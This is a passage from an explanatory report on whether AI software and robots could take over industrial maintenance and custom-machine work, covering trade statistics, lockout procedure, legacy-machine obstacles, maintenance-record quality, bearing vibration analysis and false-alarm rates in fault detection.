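# Could AI and robots replace industrial maintenance and custom-machine work?

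## What maintenance and machine-building workers do

Industrial maintenance workers inspect, repair and adjust production machinery where it runs. Factories need them because machines wear, drift out of adjustment and break, and one stopped machine often stops others on the line. Custom machine builders make equipment that no catalogue offers, usually one or a few copies of a machine for one customer's task. Retrofitting falls between the two, since workers keep the mechanical body of an existing machine and give it new controls, motors, sensors or guards.

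Whether AI software and robots could take over this work depends on what workers do hour by hour. Some of the work requires reading and reasoning, some requires strength and touch, and most jobs mix the two.

### The trades, their numbers and their pay

Industrial machinery mechanics find and fix faults in factory equipment, from conveyor belts to robotic welding arms. Millwrights install, move, dismantle and reassemble whole machines, often with cranes, and also repair them. Maintenance electricians look after a plant's motors, wiring and switchgear. Controls technicians work on the sensors and industrial computers that run the machines. Machinists cut metal parts to exact dimensions, and machine builders assemble such parts into new equipment. These jobs overlap. For example, mechanics commonly use lathes, grinders and drill presses, and many have to weld, according to *Industrial Machinery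 Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, a guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The headcounts and pay below are for May 2025 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of US employers.

| Trade | Closest category in the survey | Jobs | Median hourly pay | Mean annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial machinery mechanic | Same | 439,640 | $31.02 | $68,460 |
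| Millwright | Same | 40,330 | $31.59 | $69,780 |
| Maintenance electrician | All electricians | 757,220 | $30.38 | $71,490 |
| Controls technician | Electro-mechanical and mechatronics technologists and technicians | 15,520 | $35.53 | $76,420 |
| Controls technician | Electrical and electronics repairers, commercial and industrial equipment | 65,010 | $35.62 | $75,570 |
| Machinist | Same | 287,050 | $28.24 | $59,320 |
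| Machine builder | Engine and other machine assemblers | 34,000 | $25.82 | $57,790 |

The survey has no category for maintenance electricians, controls technicians or machine builders, so those rows are rough matches. The electricians' row is much too large because it includes people who wire houses and offices.

The median mechanic earns about a quarter more per hour than the median US worker, who makes $24.51. These wages exclude overtime, shift premiums and the employer's share of benefits, and overtime is common among mechanics, so an hour of a mechanic's time costs a plant more than $31. The survey also excludes the self-employed, such as the owner of a one-person repair business. About half of all mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights work in manufacturing, and another tenth work for firms that repair other companies' machinery. The Bureau expects the total number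 of workers in these three occupations to grow.

### An example machine and its controls

In an invented example, a food plant has a carton-packing machine built in 1994. The machine opens flat cardboard blanks into boxes, pushes the product in and glues the flaps shut. It stops twice a shift, at irregular times. Each time, the operator clears the message on the panel and presses start, and the machine runs again.

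The maker of the machine's control computer no longer sells or supports it. Years ago, somebody moved one of the sensors a few centimetres along the conveyor without updating the drawing. A bearing in the gearbox that drives the conveyor is beginning to fail. The staff know about the computer but not about the sensor or the bearing.

That computer is a programmable logic controller, or PLC. A 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how such a controller fits into a machine. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller. The controller compares it with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a motor, a switch or a valve, carries out the command and so changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. NIST's glossary defines a PLC as a solid-state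 control system with "a user-programmable memory for storing instructions", which handle functions such as logic, timing and counting. It is a rugged computer that runs one short program over and over, reading the sensors, applying the rules and switching the outputs.

On the carton machine, the moved sensor is a light beam across the conveyor. When a carton breaks the beam, the PLC opens an air valve, and a cylinder pushes the product into the carton. If no carton breaks the beam within a fixed time, the program stops the machine and the panel shows a message that a carton is missing. Each carton now reaches the beam a little later than the programmer intended because the sensor sits further along. A worn bearing may also make the belt run slightly unevenly, and together the two could make an occasional carton late enough to exceed the time limit. But a loose wire or a batch of warped cardboard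 would produce the same message.

### One repair, from the first stop to the written record

Someone first has to notice the fault. The stops make that easy here, but the bearing's only signs so far are a little extra vibration and heat, which could have several causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a mechanic who detects a vibration and must then decide whether it comes from worn belts, weak motor bearings or something else.

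Mechanics base that decision, the diagnosis, on test results, the machine's error messages and what the operators can tell them, according to VaView's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*, a careers page with data from the US government's occupational database O\*NET. The operator of the carton machine might mention that it stops more often on cold mornings. The mechanic might watch a hundred cartons go by, compare the machine with its drawing, find the sensor in the wrong place and then have to judge whether that is the cause or an old, harmless change. Much of this can be done only while the machine is running.

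Before anyone puts a hand inside, the machine must be dead and stay dead. The practice that ensures this is lockout, and in the United States the workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, prescribes its order in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*:

1. The worker learns what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each, and how to control them.
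2. A worker shuts the machine down in an orderly way.
3. The worker operates every device that physically cuts off energy, such as the electrical disconnect switch and the air valve. A stop button does not count, because it only acts on the control circuit.
4. The worker fixes a lock to each of those devices, marked with the worker's identity.
5. The worker releases or restrains whatever energy remains, for example compressed air in a cylinder or a raised part that could fall.
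6. The worker verifies that the machine really is isolated.

Normally only the person who put a lock on may take it off. The rule exempts minor adjustments during production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to it, and if other measures protect the worker. Replacing a gearbox bearing is not such an adjustment. This kind of equipment is dangerous. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, a guide from the Teamsters, a US labour union, cites undated OSHA data in which operators of packaging and wrapping equipment, printing presses and conveyors had the most accidents. The rule's purpose is to protect employees from injury, and it defines the worker who applies the lock as a person. It has no provision for a repair in which a robot reaches into the machine and no employee is near.

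Next the mechanic has to get to the part, which on the carton machine means taking off a guard, a chain and perhaps a bracket that a later owner welded across the gearbox. Firsthand's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*, a careers guide, mentions work in stooped or cramped positions and on high ladders, among greasy and dirty equipment. After thirty years, removing the part usually takes more than undoing bolts. Some bolts have rusted in place, some have rounded heads, and the bearing sits so tightly on its shaft that the mechanic needs a puller to draw it off without scoring the metal.

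Bearings come in standard sizes, so a supplier may have the right replacement. If the shaft under the bearing has worn too, no supplier will stock it, and a machinist will have to measure the old shaft, allow for the wear and turn a new one on a lathe. VaView's list includes both ordering parts and cutting and welding metal to make them.

Then the mechanic fits the new part and aligns it. The motor and gearbox shafts must line up to within a fraction of a millimetre, or the new bearing will wear out early too. The mechanic checks them with a straightedge, dial gauge or laser. If they are off, he or she loosens the motor's feet, shifts the motor slightly and measures again.

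Testing needs power, so the locks have to come off. OSHA prescribes the order: clear away the tools, move people out of the area, remove the locks, energize, test, and then shut down and lock again if more work remains. A repair may require repeating these steps several times. The mechanic then runs a trial batch, but the result is harder to interpret if the fault is random. Suppose the stops occur independently, at an average of two per eight-hour shift. The chance that a machine with the fault still in it runs for *t* hours without stopping is then e^(−*t*/4). For one hour that is 78%, so an hour without a stop is very weak evidence that the repair worked. The chance falls to 5% only after twelve hours, when the mechanic's shift has probably ended.

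The last step is to add the repair to the machine's maintenance record. At minimum, the record lists which parts the mechanic replaced and when, according to a careers page on World Possible. A useful record also includes the symptom, the cause and any change to the machine. This step is the quickest and the easiest to skip. If whoever moved the sensor in the carton machine had spent two minutes recording the change, the present diagnosis might be hours shorter.

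### Retrofits and custom machines

A retrofit of the carton machine would replace the obsolete PLC and leave the conveyor, the pusher and the glue unit alone. A controls technician first lists every wire connected to the old PLC and finds out what is at the other end. If a copy of the program survives, the technician translates it for the new PLC; if not, somebody has to work out the machine's rules by watching it run and questioning the operators. An electrician mounts and connects the new hardware, and the two check the signals one at a time before they let anything move. The last stage is commissioning, which means starting, adjusting and proving the machine on site until it runs as specified. Omissions in the drawings come to light at this stage, while the plant has no production from the machine. The retrofit can also require new isolating devices, because since January 1990 OSHA has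 required that any machine undergoing a major modification have ones that accept a lock, and older machines may lack them.

A custom build starts from a customer's product and a target, say sixty cartons a minute in a space four metres long. Engineers sketch possible designs, try the motions they are unsure of on a test rig and draw the machine in detail. The firm buys what parts it can, such as motors, valves and sensors, and machinists make the rest. Builders assemble the frame and mechanisms, electricians wire them, and a programmer writes the PLC code, often while the builders are still changing the machine. After a trial with the customer's real product, which tends to run worse than the samples did, the firm takes the machine apart and ships it. Millwrights reassemble it in the plant, which can take from a few days to several weeks. Commissioning follows, as with a retrofit. Unlike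 in ordinary manufacturing, the firm pays for all the design and all the mistakes out of the price of one machine.

### Knowledge that is not on paper

A mechanic tightening a bolt knows when to stop, but may not be able to explain how. This is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His first example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Another was using a stick to feel the way through a dark cave. A beginner feels the stick press against the palm, while a practised user feels the rock at the far end instead. A skilled mechanic can feel the parts inside a gearbox through a wrench in the same way, without seeing them.

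In industrial maintenance, the term usually covers more, including any skill that a person uses but has not written down, even if it could be. An experienced mechanic could dictate in a minute that a particular machine jams when the cardboard is damp, and software could store the remark. But the mechanic couldn't dictate the feel of a thread about to strip, so a robot would have to learn it through its own sensors and practice.

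Nobody has measured how much of the trade is tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, but training times give a hint. The Department of Energy's *Career Map* for industrial equipment mechanics notes that they often need years of training and experience before they can diagnose every problem they meet. According to the Bureau, millwrights' apprenticeships last three or four years, and each year includes at least 144 hours of technical instruction and up to 2,000 hours of paid work on the job. That is up to about fourteen hours of work for every hour of instruction. The ratio fits the idea that workers learn things through practice that they can't learn through instruction, though it could also arise because apprentices are useful labour.

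### Tasks and occupations

A task is one piece of work, such as replacing a bearing. An occupation is a set of tasks that employers hire one person to do. VaView's task list for mechanics includes lubrication, welding, programming computer-controlled machinery, ordering parts and showing operators how equipment works. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) examined 19 core studies of AI and employment and found that researchers typically score single tasks or abilities first, then add up the scores to rate the occupation. A high total does not mean that the job disappears.

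Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing the carton machine takes a mechanic six hours: three to find the cause, one for parts and paperwork, and two for the repair itself. Software that cuts the search to half an hour saves two and a half hours, over 40% of the labour, but a mechanic must still do the rest. Across a large plant, the same saving might let the employer manage with fewer mechanics, or let the existing ones get to repairs they now put off. Automating a task can therefore shrink an occupation without replacing it. To replace the occupation, machines would have to do all of its tasks, including odd jobs that aren't on any list, and move from one task to the next without help.

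So for each step of a repair, retrofit or custom build, the question is whether a plant could get it done without a skilled person on site, what would do it instead, and at what cost. Both "skilled" and "on site" matter. An operator who changes a sensor by following an AI model's instructions on a phone would meet the condition, and so would a robot that a specialist steers from another city, although both still need a person.

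## What makes old machinery hard to automate

A legacy machine is an old machine still in use whose maker, parts, software or drawings are wholly or partly gone. The 1994 carton machine, for example, has an obsolete controller and a drawing that shows a sensor in its old position. A mechanic who distrusts the drawing can look at the machine. Diagnostic software relies only on drawings, records and sensor signals, so an error in any of them carries over into the diagnosis. A robot at the machine can check the sensor with a camera, but it also has to do physical work such as removing a rusted bolt.

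### How old the equipment is

Equipment in US factories that make durable goods, such as metals, machinery and vehicles, was 9.2 years old on average in 2022 and 2023, the highest since 2011, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Assessing U.S. Competitiveness in Durable Goods Manufacturing* (2025). The report uses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates of the country's stock of factories and equipment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical equipment hits oldest average age since 1945* cites a BEA figure of 10 years for industrial equipment in 2015, but that is a different category, so the two figures don't show that equipment has become younger. The BEA's director, Arora (2026), suggests also using the bureau's accounts to work out how much service life various kinds of capital have left.

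The nine-year average probably understates the age of the machines that mechanics maintain. The BEA weights equipment by its depreciated value, so a two-year-old welding line counts heavily and a thirty-year-old packing machine counts for almost nothing, even if the plant can't ship anything without it. The durable-goods figure also includes computers and other equipment that firms replace quickly.

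### Drawings, changes and programs

Drawings become inaccurate because people change machines without updating the drawings. *Automated data-driven creation of the Digital Twin of a brownfield plant* (2022) describes how engineers in existing plants routinely alter the control software on site by trial and error and document small improvements poorly or not at all. Braun, Jazdi and colleagues report in *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of a methodology for the Digital Twin creation* (2023) that the documents of older production systems, mostly on paper, are often missing or outdated for this reason.

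Some of the difficulty starts with the machine builder. In *Technical Debt as indicator for weaknesses in engineering of automated production systems*, Dong, Ocker and Vogel-Heuser surveyed 48 German suppliers of these systems and found that shortcuts taken under time pressure brought some immediate benefit but significantly more work later. Dong and Vogel-Heuser also surveyed machine and plant builders for *Semi-automatic assessment of lack of control code documentation in automated production systems* and concluded that documentation is still a major problem for them.

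None of these works measures what share of drawings is wrong, and many plants don't know. Éthier and Roy (2025), in *The Importance of Maintaining P&ID Accuracy*, note that many industries don't regularly audit their piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how pipes, valves and instruments connect. In one of their examples, from an unnamed gas processing plant, the diagram showed an isolation valve in the wrong place. Operators closed the wrong valve during routine maintenance, and the pressure surge ruptured a pipeline.

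Wrong drawings mislead people, but they hinder software and robots more. Software would look for the carton machine's fault at the sensor's old position. A robot following a stored model of the machine could drive its arm into the bracket welded across the gearbox, unless its cameras detected the difference in time.

A lost program mainly hinders software. The PLC usually still holds a working copy, but the version with the programmer's names and comments may have been on a laptop that left with its owner. Without those names, an AI model can't easily tell that input 14 is the light beam. Sometimes the working copy is lost too. Control Design's *Legacy PLC maintenance prevents memory loss due to battery failure* (2026) explains that older PLCs keep their program in memory that needs constant power, with a battery to cover interruptions. If the battery is dead when the power goes off, the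 program is erased. This could happen when a mechanic locks out the power to change a bearing, if the machine's main switch also feeds the PLC. The machine then wouldn't restart, even with the new bearing fitted correctly.

### Old controllers and missing sensors

Even an intact controller can be hard to access. Salkie (2017), in *Legacy Industrial Control Systems*, warned that maintaining or replacing some systems requires MS-DOS or Windows XP, running on either an old computer or a modern one that emulates it. Other controllers send data in an unpublished format or have no network connection. An AI model that reads PLC code well can't help until someone retrieves the code from the controller. Engineers have found ways around some of these problems. *Data science on industrial data* (2020) cites work on a device that monitors traffic on Profibus, an older factory network, and on low-cost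 sensors for existing plants.

Plants also differ in how well they keep track of their control equipment. The research firm Statista surveyed 187 people at European organisations with at least 300 employees for a report by octoplant, which sells software for managing such equipment. Only 33% of the organisations, and 12% of those with 300 to 499 employees, had a fully automated central inventory. The others keep their lists partly by hand, so an AI system would often have to start with an inventory that may be accurate but depends on people remembering to update it.

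The lack of sensors is a separate obstacle, again mainly for software. A machine of this age typically has only the sensors it needs to run. The carton machine has a light beam but nothing that measures vibration, so the PLC's data contain little or no trace of the failing bearing. Better analysis can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up, so someone has to fit a sensor, which may be cheap but is physical work.

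### The quality of maintenance records

Software also needs a machine's history, and most of that is in work orders, the records that authorise and describe each job. *Plant Memory* (2026) lists the flaws in one month of real work orders from a rice-processing plant. One elevator had three orders, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing linked them as a recurring problem. Bearings were abbreviated to "brg". The orders recorded costs and materials but mostly left out the symptom, the cause and the action taken, so a mechanic would struggle to find a pattern in them.

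Many maintenance jobs are never logged. Limble, which sells maintenance software, surveyed over 200 organisations, and Facilities Dive reports that only 12% of them consistently log at least 90% of their work. Another 20% log less than half of their technicians' work orders, according to Food Manufacturing's *Maintenance Report a Stark Reality Check for Manufacturing Pros*. Limble has an interest in making the problem look large, though the organisations were reporting on their own discipline and had some reason to understate it.

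Conte, Bolland and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Quality on Maintenance Work Order Analysis*, attribute the gaps to mechanics entering data by hand, with little time, and often in systems poorly suited to their work. Drop-down menus don't reliably reduce errors and can even increase them. Conte and colleagues also found that the errors are probably not random, which is worse for statistics than a high error rate alone. For instance, if mechanics skip the paperwork on the most hectic days, the log will have the least data on the worst breakdowns, and software that learns from it will underestimate them.

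*Best Practices Framework for Improving Maintenance Data Quality* (Lukens, Naik and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly incomplete maintenance records can distort a figure. In its anonymised, illustrative example of about 8,000 pump repairs, only two were marked as failures because the company didn't use that field. The average time between failures came out at more than 48,000 months, or about 4,000 years. When a program classified the repairs from their written descriptions, the average fell to 15 months.

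Large language models can now relabel maintenance records in much more detail. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to process 16,316 records from 280 wind turbines, mostly 17 to 22 years old, in about seven hours. The model assigned 24.5% of the records a different type of work from the original label, often changing a repair to an inspection or a reset. This was partly because the study used finer categories than the log.

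The results were much worse for the 1,251 records where nobody had entered which system of the turbine the job concerned. The workflow accepted the model's answer for only 39.6% of them, which Malyi and colleagues link to the sparse text in those records. About 21% of all records ended up with no identifiable failure mode, meaning how the part failed. When Malyi checked 800 records against the original text, he approved 94.8% of the system codes but only 77.5% of the failure-mode results. The check was lenient, since an unchanged label passed unless the text clearly contradicted it. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't recover a cause that no mechanic wrote down.

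### Few copies, few failures

A one-off machine yields little failure data, even with perfect records. Suppose the carton machine's conveyor bearing has failed five times in thirty years, or once every six years on average. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average time between failures runs from about 2.6 to 18.5 years. The plant couldn't tell from this whether to replace the bearing every three years or leave it for ten. The records also contain no examples of failures that haven't happened yet.

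When one machine produces too little data, the usual remedy is to pool data from similar machines. The turbines that Malyi and colleagues studied produced 15,009 records, about 54 per turbine in nine years. The study divides a turbine into 19 systems, which leaves an average of fewer than three records per system for each turbine. The analysis works because there are 280 turbines of just 12 models, but a custom machine has no such fleet to draw on.

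Machines of the same family don't stay alike either. *Exploring Code Clones in Programmable Logic Controller Software* (2017) examined 191,000 lines of control software from a large maker of metal-processing machinery. The maker's developers copied existing code, sometimes whole subsystems, and adapted the copies to support new machine types. Owners then make their own changes after delivery. If the food plant had bought two identical carton machines in 1994, one might have a new motor by now and the other a moved sensor and a welded bracket. The right diagnosis for one could be wrong for the other, and a robot movement that works on one could cause a collision on the other.

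The scarcity is less severe for standard components, because thousands of other machines use the same bearing and an AI model can draw on what people have written about bearings in general. But it can't learn from general knowledge how the parts of this particular machine, such as the moved sensor and the uneven belt, affect one another. Rare jobs are a further problem for robots, because a job that comes up every six years gives them little practice and leaves few repairs over which to spread the set-up cost.

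### Wear, rust and discontinued parts

A drawing that was accurate in 1994 no longer gives the right dimensions for a shaft that has since worn, so software needs someone to supply new measurements. Wear and corrosion are a much larger obstacle for a robot because they make the result of each movement uncertain. A new bolt comes out with a predictable force, but a rusted one may turn, stick or snap. A mechanic finds out which by feel, then tries penetrating oil, heat or a drill, each of which can damage the surrounding parts. An AI model can suggest a sensible order for these methods, but a person or robot still has to carry them out and stop before the bolt snaps.

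Discontinued parts hinder people, software and robots alike. Rockwell Automation's *Why Managing Outdated Technology Matters to Manufacturers* describes a maker of drywall products whose obsolete PLC-5 controllers failed increasingly often while spares became scarcer. Rockwell sells the replacements, so it isn't a neutral source, but one would expect stock to age and spares to dwindle after production stops. Software can search second-hand dealers much faster than a person. If the dealers don't have the part, somebody has to remake it or change the machine to take a different one.

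### Machines designed for human bodies

Maintainability is how easily a machine can be kept working or repaired. In Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, Professor Diego Galar argues that engineers have always defined it by how far people can reach, how much force they can safely apply, and what they can see, hear, feel and smell. Layouts that suit people may not suit robots. A part that is easy to reach by hand can be out of reach for a robot arm with a limited range of motion, and a shiny surface can blind a camera. A technician in an awkward space shifts posture, changes the order of the work or improvises a tool. Galar thinks robots can't adapt in this way, so for them every undocumented change is "a potential dead end".

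Galar proposes designing new machines so that robots can interpret them. A robot should be able to identify each part without context, read its condition from sensors, and tell from a connector's shape how to handle it. On a new carton machine, for example, a designer might mount the gearbox on a rail with one standard latch. A robot could then pull out the whole unit and leave work on the bearing to a workshop. Galar points out that a maintainability standard updated in 2025 doesn't specify who does the maintenance, but in practice is based on a person doing it.

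Galar gives no trials or measurements, and he overstates one point. He writes that robots rarely carry out repairs because machines require human intuition, not because robots lack dexterity. Both could be reasons. A robot that adapted as well as a technician would have little need for redesigned machines. His proposal to redesign machines is still sensible, because simpler tasks are also easier for robots with poor dexterity.

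The larger difficulty is how slowly factories replace equipment. Suppose every new machine from 2027 suits robots, and factories replace an equal share of their machines each year and scrap them all at the same age. An average age of 9.2 years then implies a working life of about 18 years. Half the machines would still be old designs in 2036, and the last would go in about 2045. The actual change would almost certainly be slower, because the 9.2-year figure gives old machines too little weight and some machines stay in use much longer than average. Builders also have little reason to pay for robot-friendly features until their customers own repair robots, and customers have little reason to buy those robots until machines have the features.

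Recent investment doesn't suggest that plants will replace old machinery faster. Silverado Policy Accelerator found that in every year but one from 2016 to 2023, US durable-goods manufacturers invested less in equipment than they had in 2014–15. Their capacity in 2024 was only 4% above its 2008 level. When plants modernise, they often keep part of the old system. ABB's *Managing the impact of outdated control systems* attributes this to the cost and risk of replacing a whole control system at once, though ABB sells the stepwise upgrades it recommends.

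Mechanics can apply some of Galar's idea to old machines, however. During an ordinary repair, they could stick a machine-readable label on each part or replace odd fasteners with standard ones.

### Rebuilding the missing information

Missing information may not always be a barrier to automation, because much of it can still be recovered from the machine. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) notes that engineers must reconstruct an existing plant's current state from scanned drawings and outdated records before they can assess any change. This work is tedious, but it is finite and its cost can be estimated.

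Braun and colleagues studied a small automated warehouse at the University of Stuttgart with 35 sensors and 25 actuators. They asked ten experts how long it would take to build a digital model of it by hand, and the median estimate was seven working days, or roughly an hour per device. With software that analysed the PLC program, the recorded signals and the tracked position of the product, the job took about two days. Most of that time went into collecting and preparing data, and the analysis itself ran in under half an hour.

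The warehouse was an easy case because it was a research system whose program was available. Even so, a different version of the same maker's programming software added four hours of work. The carton machine's controller is far older and would add more. The automated method also mainly reconstructed how the components relate, which is only part of a complete model.

Laser scans and photographs can also produce a 3D model of a machine, and Braun and colleagues report that industry already uses them. But such a model contains no wiring or program logic, and scanning can't capture the inside of a closed gearbox. Image analysis can read old circuit diagrams, including the changes that electricians mark in red on the copy beside the machine, which may well be the plant's most accurate drawing.

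LLMs are useful here because they can compare sources that used to require different specialists. For example, a model could compare an operator's photograph of the conveyor with the original drawing and detect that the sensor has moved. The comparison wouldn't establish whether the move causes the stops.

Plants can also keep better records from now on, which won't fill in the previous thirty years but can keep the gap from growing. In an illustrative case from Lukens and colleagues, a company that began to track missing costs raised the share of work orders with a recorded cost from about 20% to over 90% within three years.

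### What better software removes and what it leaves

Better software can recover information that survives on paper, in the controller or in view of a camera, but it can't recover what nobody recorded or do physical work such as loosening a bolt. The table uses this distinction to show whether better software could help with each obstacle. "Software" here means programs that analyse and advise, not ones that control a robot's movements.

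| Obstacle | Mainly hinders | What better software can remove | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or wrong drawings | Both | Most of the redrawing | Taking pictures; parts out of sight |
| Undocumented changes | Both | Comparing the machine with its drawing | Reasons that nobody recorded |
| Lost program source | Software | Much of the work of explaining the surviving copy | Programs with no surviving copy |
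| Obsolete controllers and closed protocols | Software | Some decoding of unknown data formats | Connecting to the hardware; hardware failures |
| Few sensors | Software | Very little | Fitting sensors |
| Poor maintenance logs | Software | Abbreviations, wrong labels, unlinked repairs | Jobs and causes that nobody logged |
| Few copies of a machine | Both | Part of the gap, through knowledge of standard components | Faults peculiar to the machine; lack of practice for robots |
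| Discontinued parts | Both | The search for spares | Making or adapting a part |
| Wear, corrosion and seized fasteners | Robots | The choice of method | Measuring, loosening and removing |
| Layouts for human bodies | Robots | Planning a route to the part | Reach, grip and touch |

Much of the work that software can't do requires hands but little skill, such as photographing a machine or clipping on a vibration sensor. If an operator does this, software might take over much of the diagnosis on an old machine without a skilled mechanic present. But removing a seized bearing from a worn shaft without damaging the shaft takes tacit skill.

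## Finding the fault: monitoring and diagnosis

Condition monitoring means measuring vibration, heat, current or oil to detect a developing fault before the machine breaks down. Diagnosis starts from a symptom, such as a stop or an alarm, and works back to the cause. On the 1994 carton machine, monitoring could catch the failing gearbox bearing, but only diagnosis can explain the random stops. Both are mainly gathering and interpreting information, so software has a better chance of doing them than of doing most of a mechanic's job.

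### Detecting a worn bearing from its vibration

A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still in the housing, and balls that roll between them. Suppose a small pit forms in the track on the outer ring, known as the outer race. Every ball that rolls over the pit knocks the housing slightly. The number of knocks per second is the outer-race frequency:

(*N*/2) × *f* × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos *φ*)

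Here *N* is the number of balls, *f* is the shaft's speed in turns per second, *d* is a ball's diameter and *D* is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle *φ* is the angle at which the balls press on the races, which is zero if the bearing carries only sideways load. Suppose the gearbox bearing has 8 balls, the shaft turns 25 times a second, *d*/*D* is 0.2 and *φ* is zero, so cos *φ* is 1. The frequency is then 4 × 25 × 0.8 = 80 hertz.

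The formula follows from how the balls move. They roll between a moving ring and a fixed one, so they circle the shaft at less than half its speed, in this case 10 times a second. Eight balls each passing the pit 10 times a second make 80 knocks a second. For a pit in the inner race, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and the result is 120 hertz, so the frequency also indicates which ring is damaged.

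The knocks are faint beside the noise of the gears and the motor, but each one makes the metal ring briefly at a much higher frequency, often thousands of hertz. In envelope analysis, software keeps only that ringing, traces how its strength rises and falls, and checks for a pattern that repeats 80 times per second. Calculating that rate requires the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. On an old machine without drawings, someone may have to open the gearbox to read the number on the bearing.

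Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report that computers already detect and classify bearing faults, but that plants still largely depend on human analysts to judge how severe a fault is, how long the part will last and when to replace it. They reproduce notes that analysts attached to signals from a paper machine, including one on a roller that reads "BPFO clearly visible in env3, but low levels. Keep watch". BPFO is the bearing's outer-race fault frequency and env3 is a filtered signal. Similarly, Rezika (2026), in *Physical AI on the Shop Floor*, thinks that mobile robots suit inspection rounds, but that deciding whether an odd reading is harmless still takes experience.

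### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a plant monitors 20 machines for 50 weeks, which makes 1,000 machine-weeks, and that a machine has a real fault in five of them. The detector catches 90% of the faulty weeks and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. On average, the year looks like this:

| Machine-weeks | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Healthy | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
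| Total | 54.25 | 945.75 | 1,000 |

Only 4.5 of about 54 alarms, or 8%, are correct, even though the detector isn't especially bad. Healthy weeks outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more alarms than the faults do. Catching all five faults would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 47%.

Real systems have the same problem. Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier, and report that less than 20% of alarms are informative. The analysts particularly wanted fewer alarms from faulty cables and sensors. Even an operator knocking against a cable can make the signal look like a fault.

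Operators of these systems can require stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, but the systems will then miss more faults. The right threshold is hard to find. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) describes a program that predicts failures in ship systems. The program, tried on data from the shipbuilder Fincantieri, could produce too many false alarms if its threshold was badly chosen. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) covers a month of live failure prediction on more than 10,000 graphics processors in a computing cluster. The developers tuned the system for few false alarms because each one required staff to move work elsewhere and inspect the hardware. They keep the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed.

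A second check is often the better remedy. If a plant follows every alarm with another test that has the same error rates but errs independently, about 62% of the faults flagged by both will be real. The second test could be as simple as an operator holding a thermometer to the gearbox. It has to be independent, so reading the same vibration sensor again doesn't help if its cable is loose.

### From the laboratory to the factory

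Researchers usually train fault detectors on public recordings from test rigs, and they often report accuracies close to 100%. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these results to data leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about the test data that the model would not have in real use. In a typical case, researchers cut the recordings of one bearing into short pieces, train on some and test on the rest. The model can then label the test pieces by recognising the bearing's background noise, without learning what a fault sounds like.

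Vieira and colleagues checked how 18 papers from 2025 split their data into training and test sets. Eight split it at random and nine by operating condition, such as load. Either method can put the same bearing in both sets. The remaining paper gave no details. In earlier studies they cite, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% when researchers tested on bearings the model had never encountered. Part of that drop could have come from training on fewer bearings. To check, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings, and the gap between familiar and new bearings remained. In one simulation the best possible accuracy was 90.3%, yet a model scored higher than that on bearings from its own training set, which it could only do by memorising them.

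The method still has some value when it is tested honestly. On recordings from the University of Ottawa, the best model caught 90% of outer-race faults in unfamiliar bearings and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the recordings without one. For faults in the cage, the part that spaces the balls, the false-alarm rate was 46%. If the 7.6% false-alarm rate applied to machine-weeks in the example above, fewer than 6% of the alarms would be right. That comparison is rough, because the model judged one-second recordings and a plant would combine many of them. Performance improved when the training data included more bearings, but the owner of a one-off machine can't supply that variety.

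Löwenmark and colleagues had the same difficulty with factory data. A simple program found stored signals similar to a new one and predicted the fault from the notes attached to them. It was right 82% of the time when the store included signals from the same component, partly because the store then also held the analyst's note on that very fault. Without signals from that component, accuracy fell to 36%. On this harder task, an LLM that read the retrieved notes in context got 92 of 130 cases right (71%), counting 20 that were only partly right. Another LLM graded the answers, though an experienced analyst also reviewed ten of the cases.

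The false-alarm test was much smaller. The LLM received data recorded after a part had been replaced in 20 cases, and it raised one real false alarm. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 25%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the detector is excellent or useless.

Surveys of whole factories give more favourable but less certain results. A NIST survey of US manufacturers found that 45.7% of maintenance was reactive (repair after a breakdown), 31.8% was preventive (usually work on a fixed schedule) and 17.3% was predictive (work prompted by measurements). *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques* reports that the half of the plants that relied less on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime than the other half. Among plants that had moved away from reactive work, those that leaned towards predictive maintenance had 18.5%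 less unplanned downtime than those that leaned towards preventive maintenance.

These figures show only associations. A plant with newer machines and spare staff would have fewer breakdowns and could also afford sensors more easily. Still, the figures suggest that much of the gain comes from planning maintenance at all, which a plant can do with a calendar.

### Diagnosing the random stops

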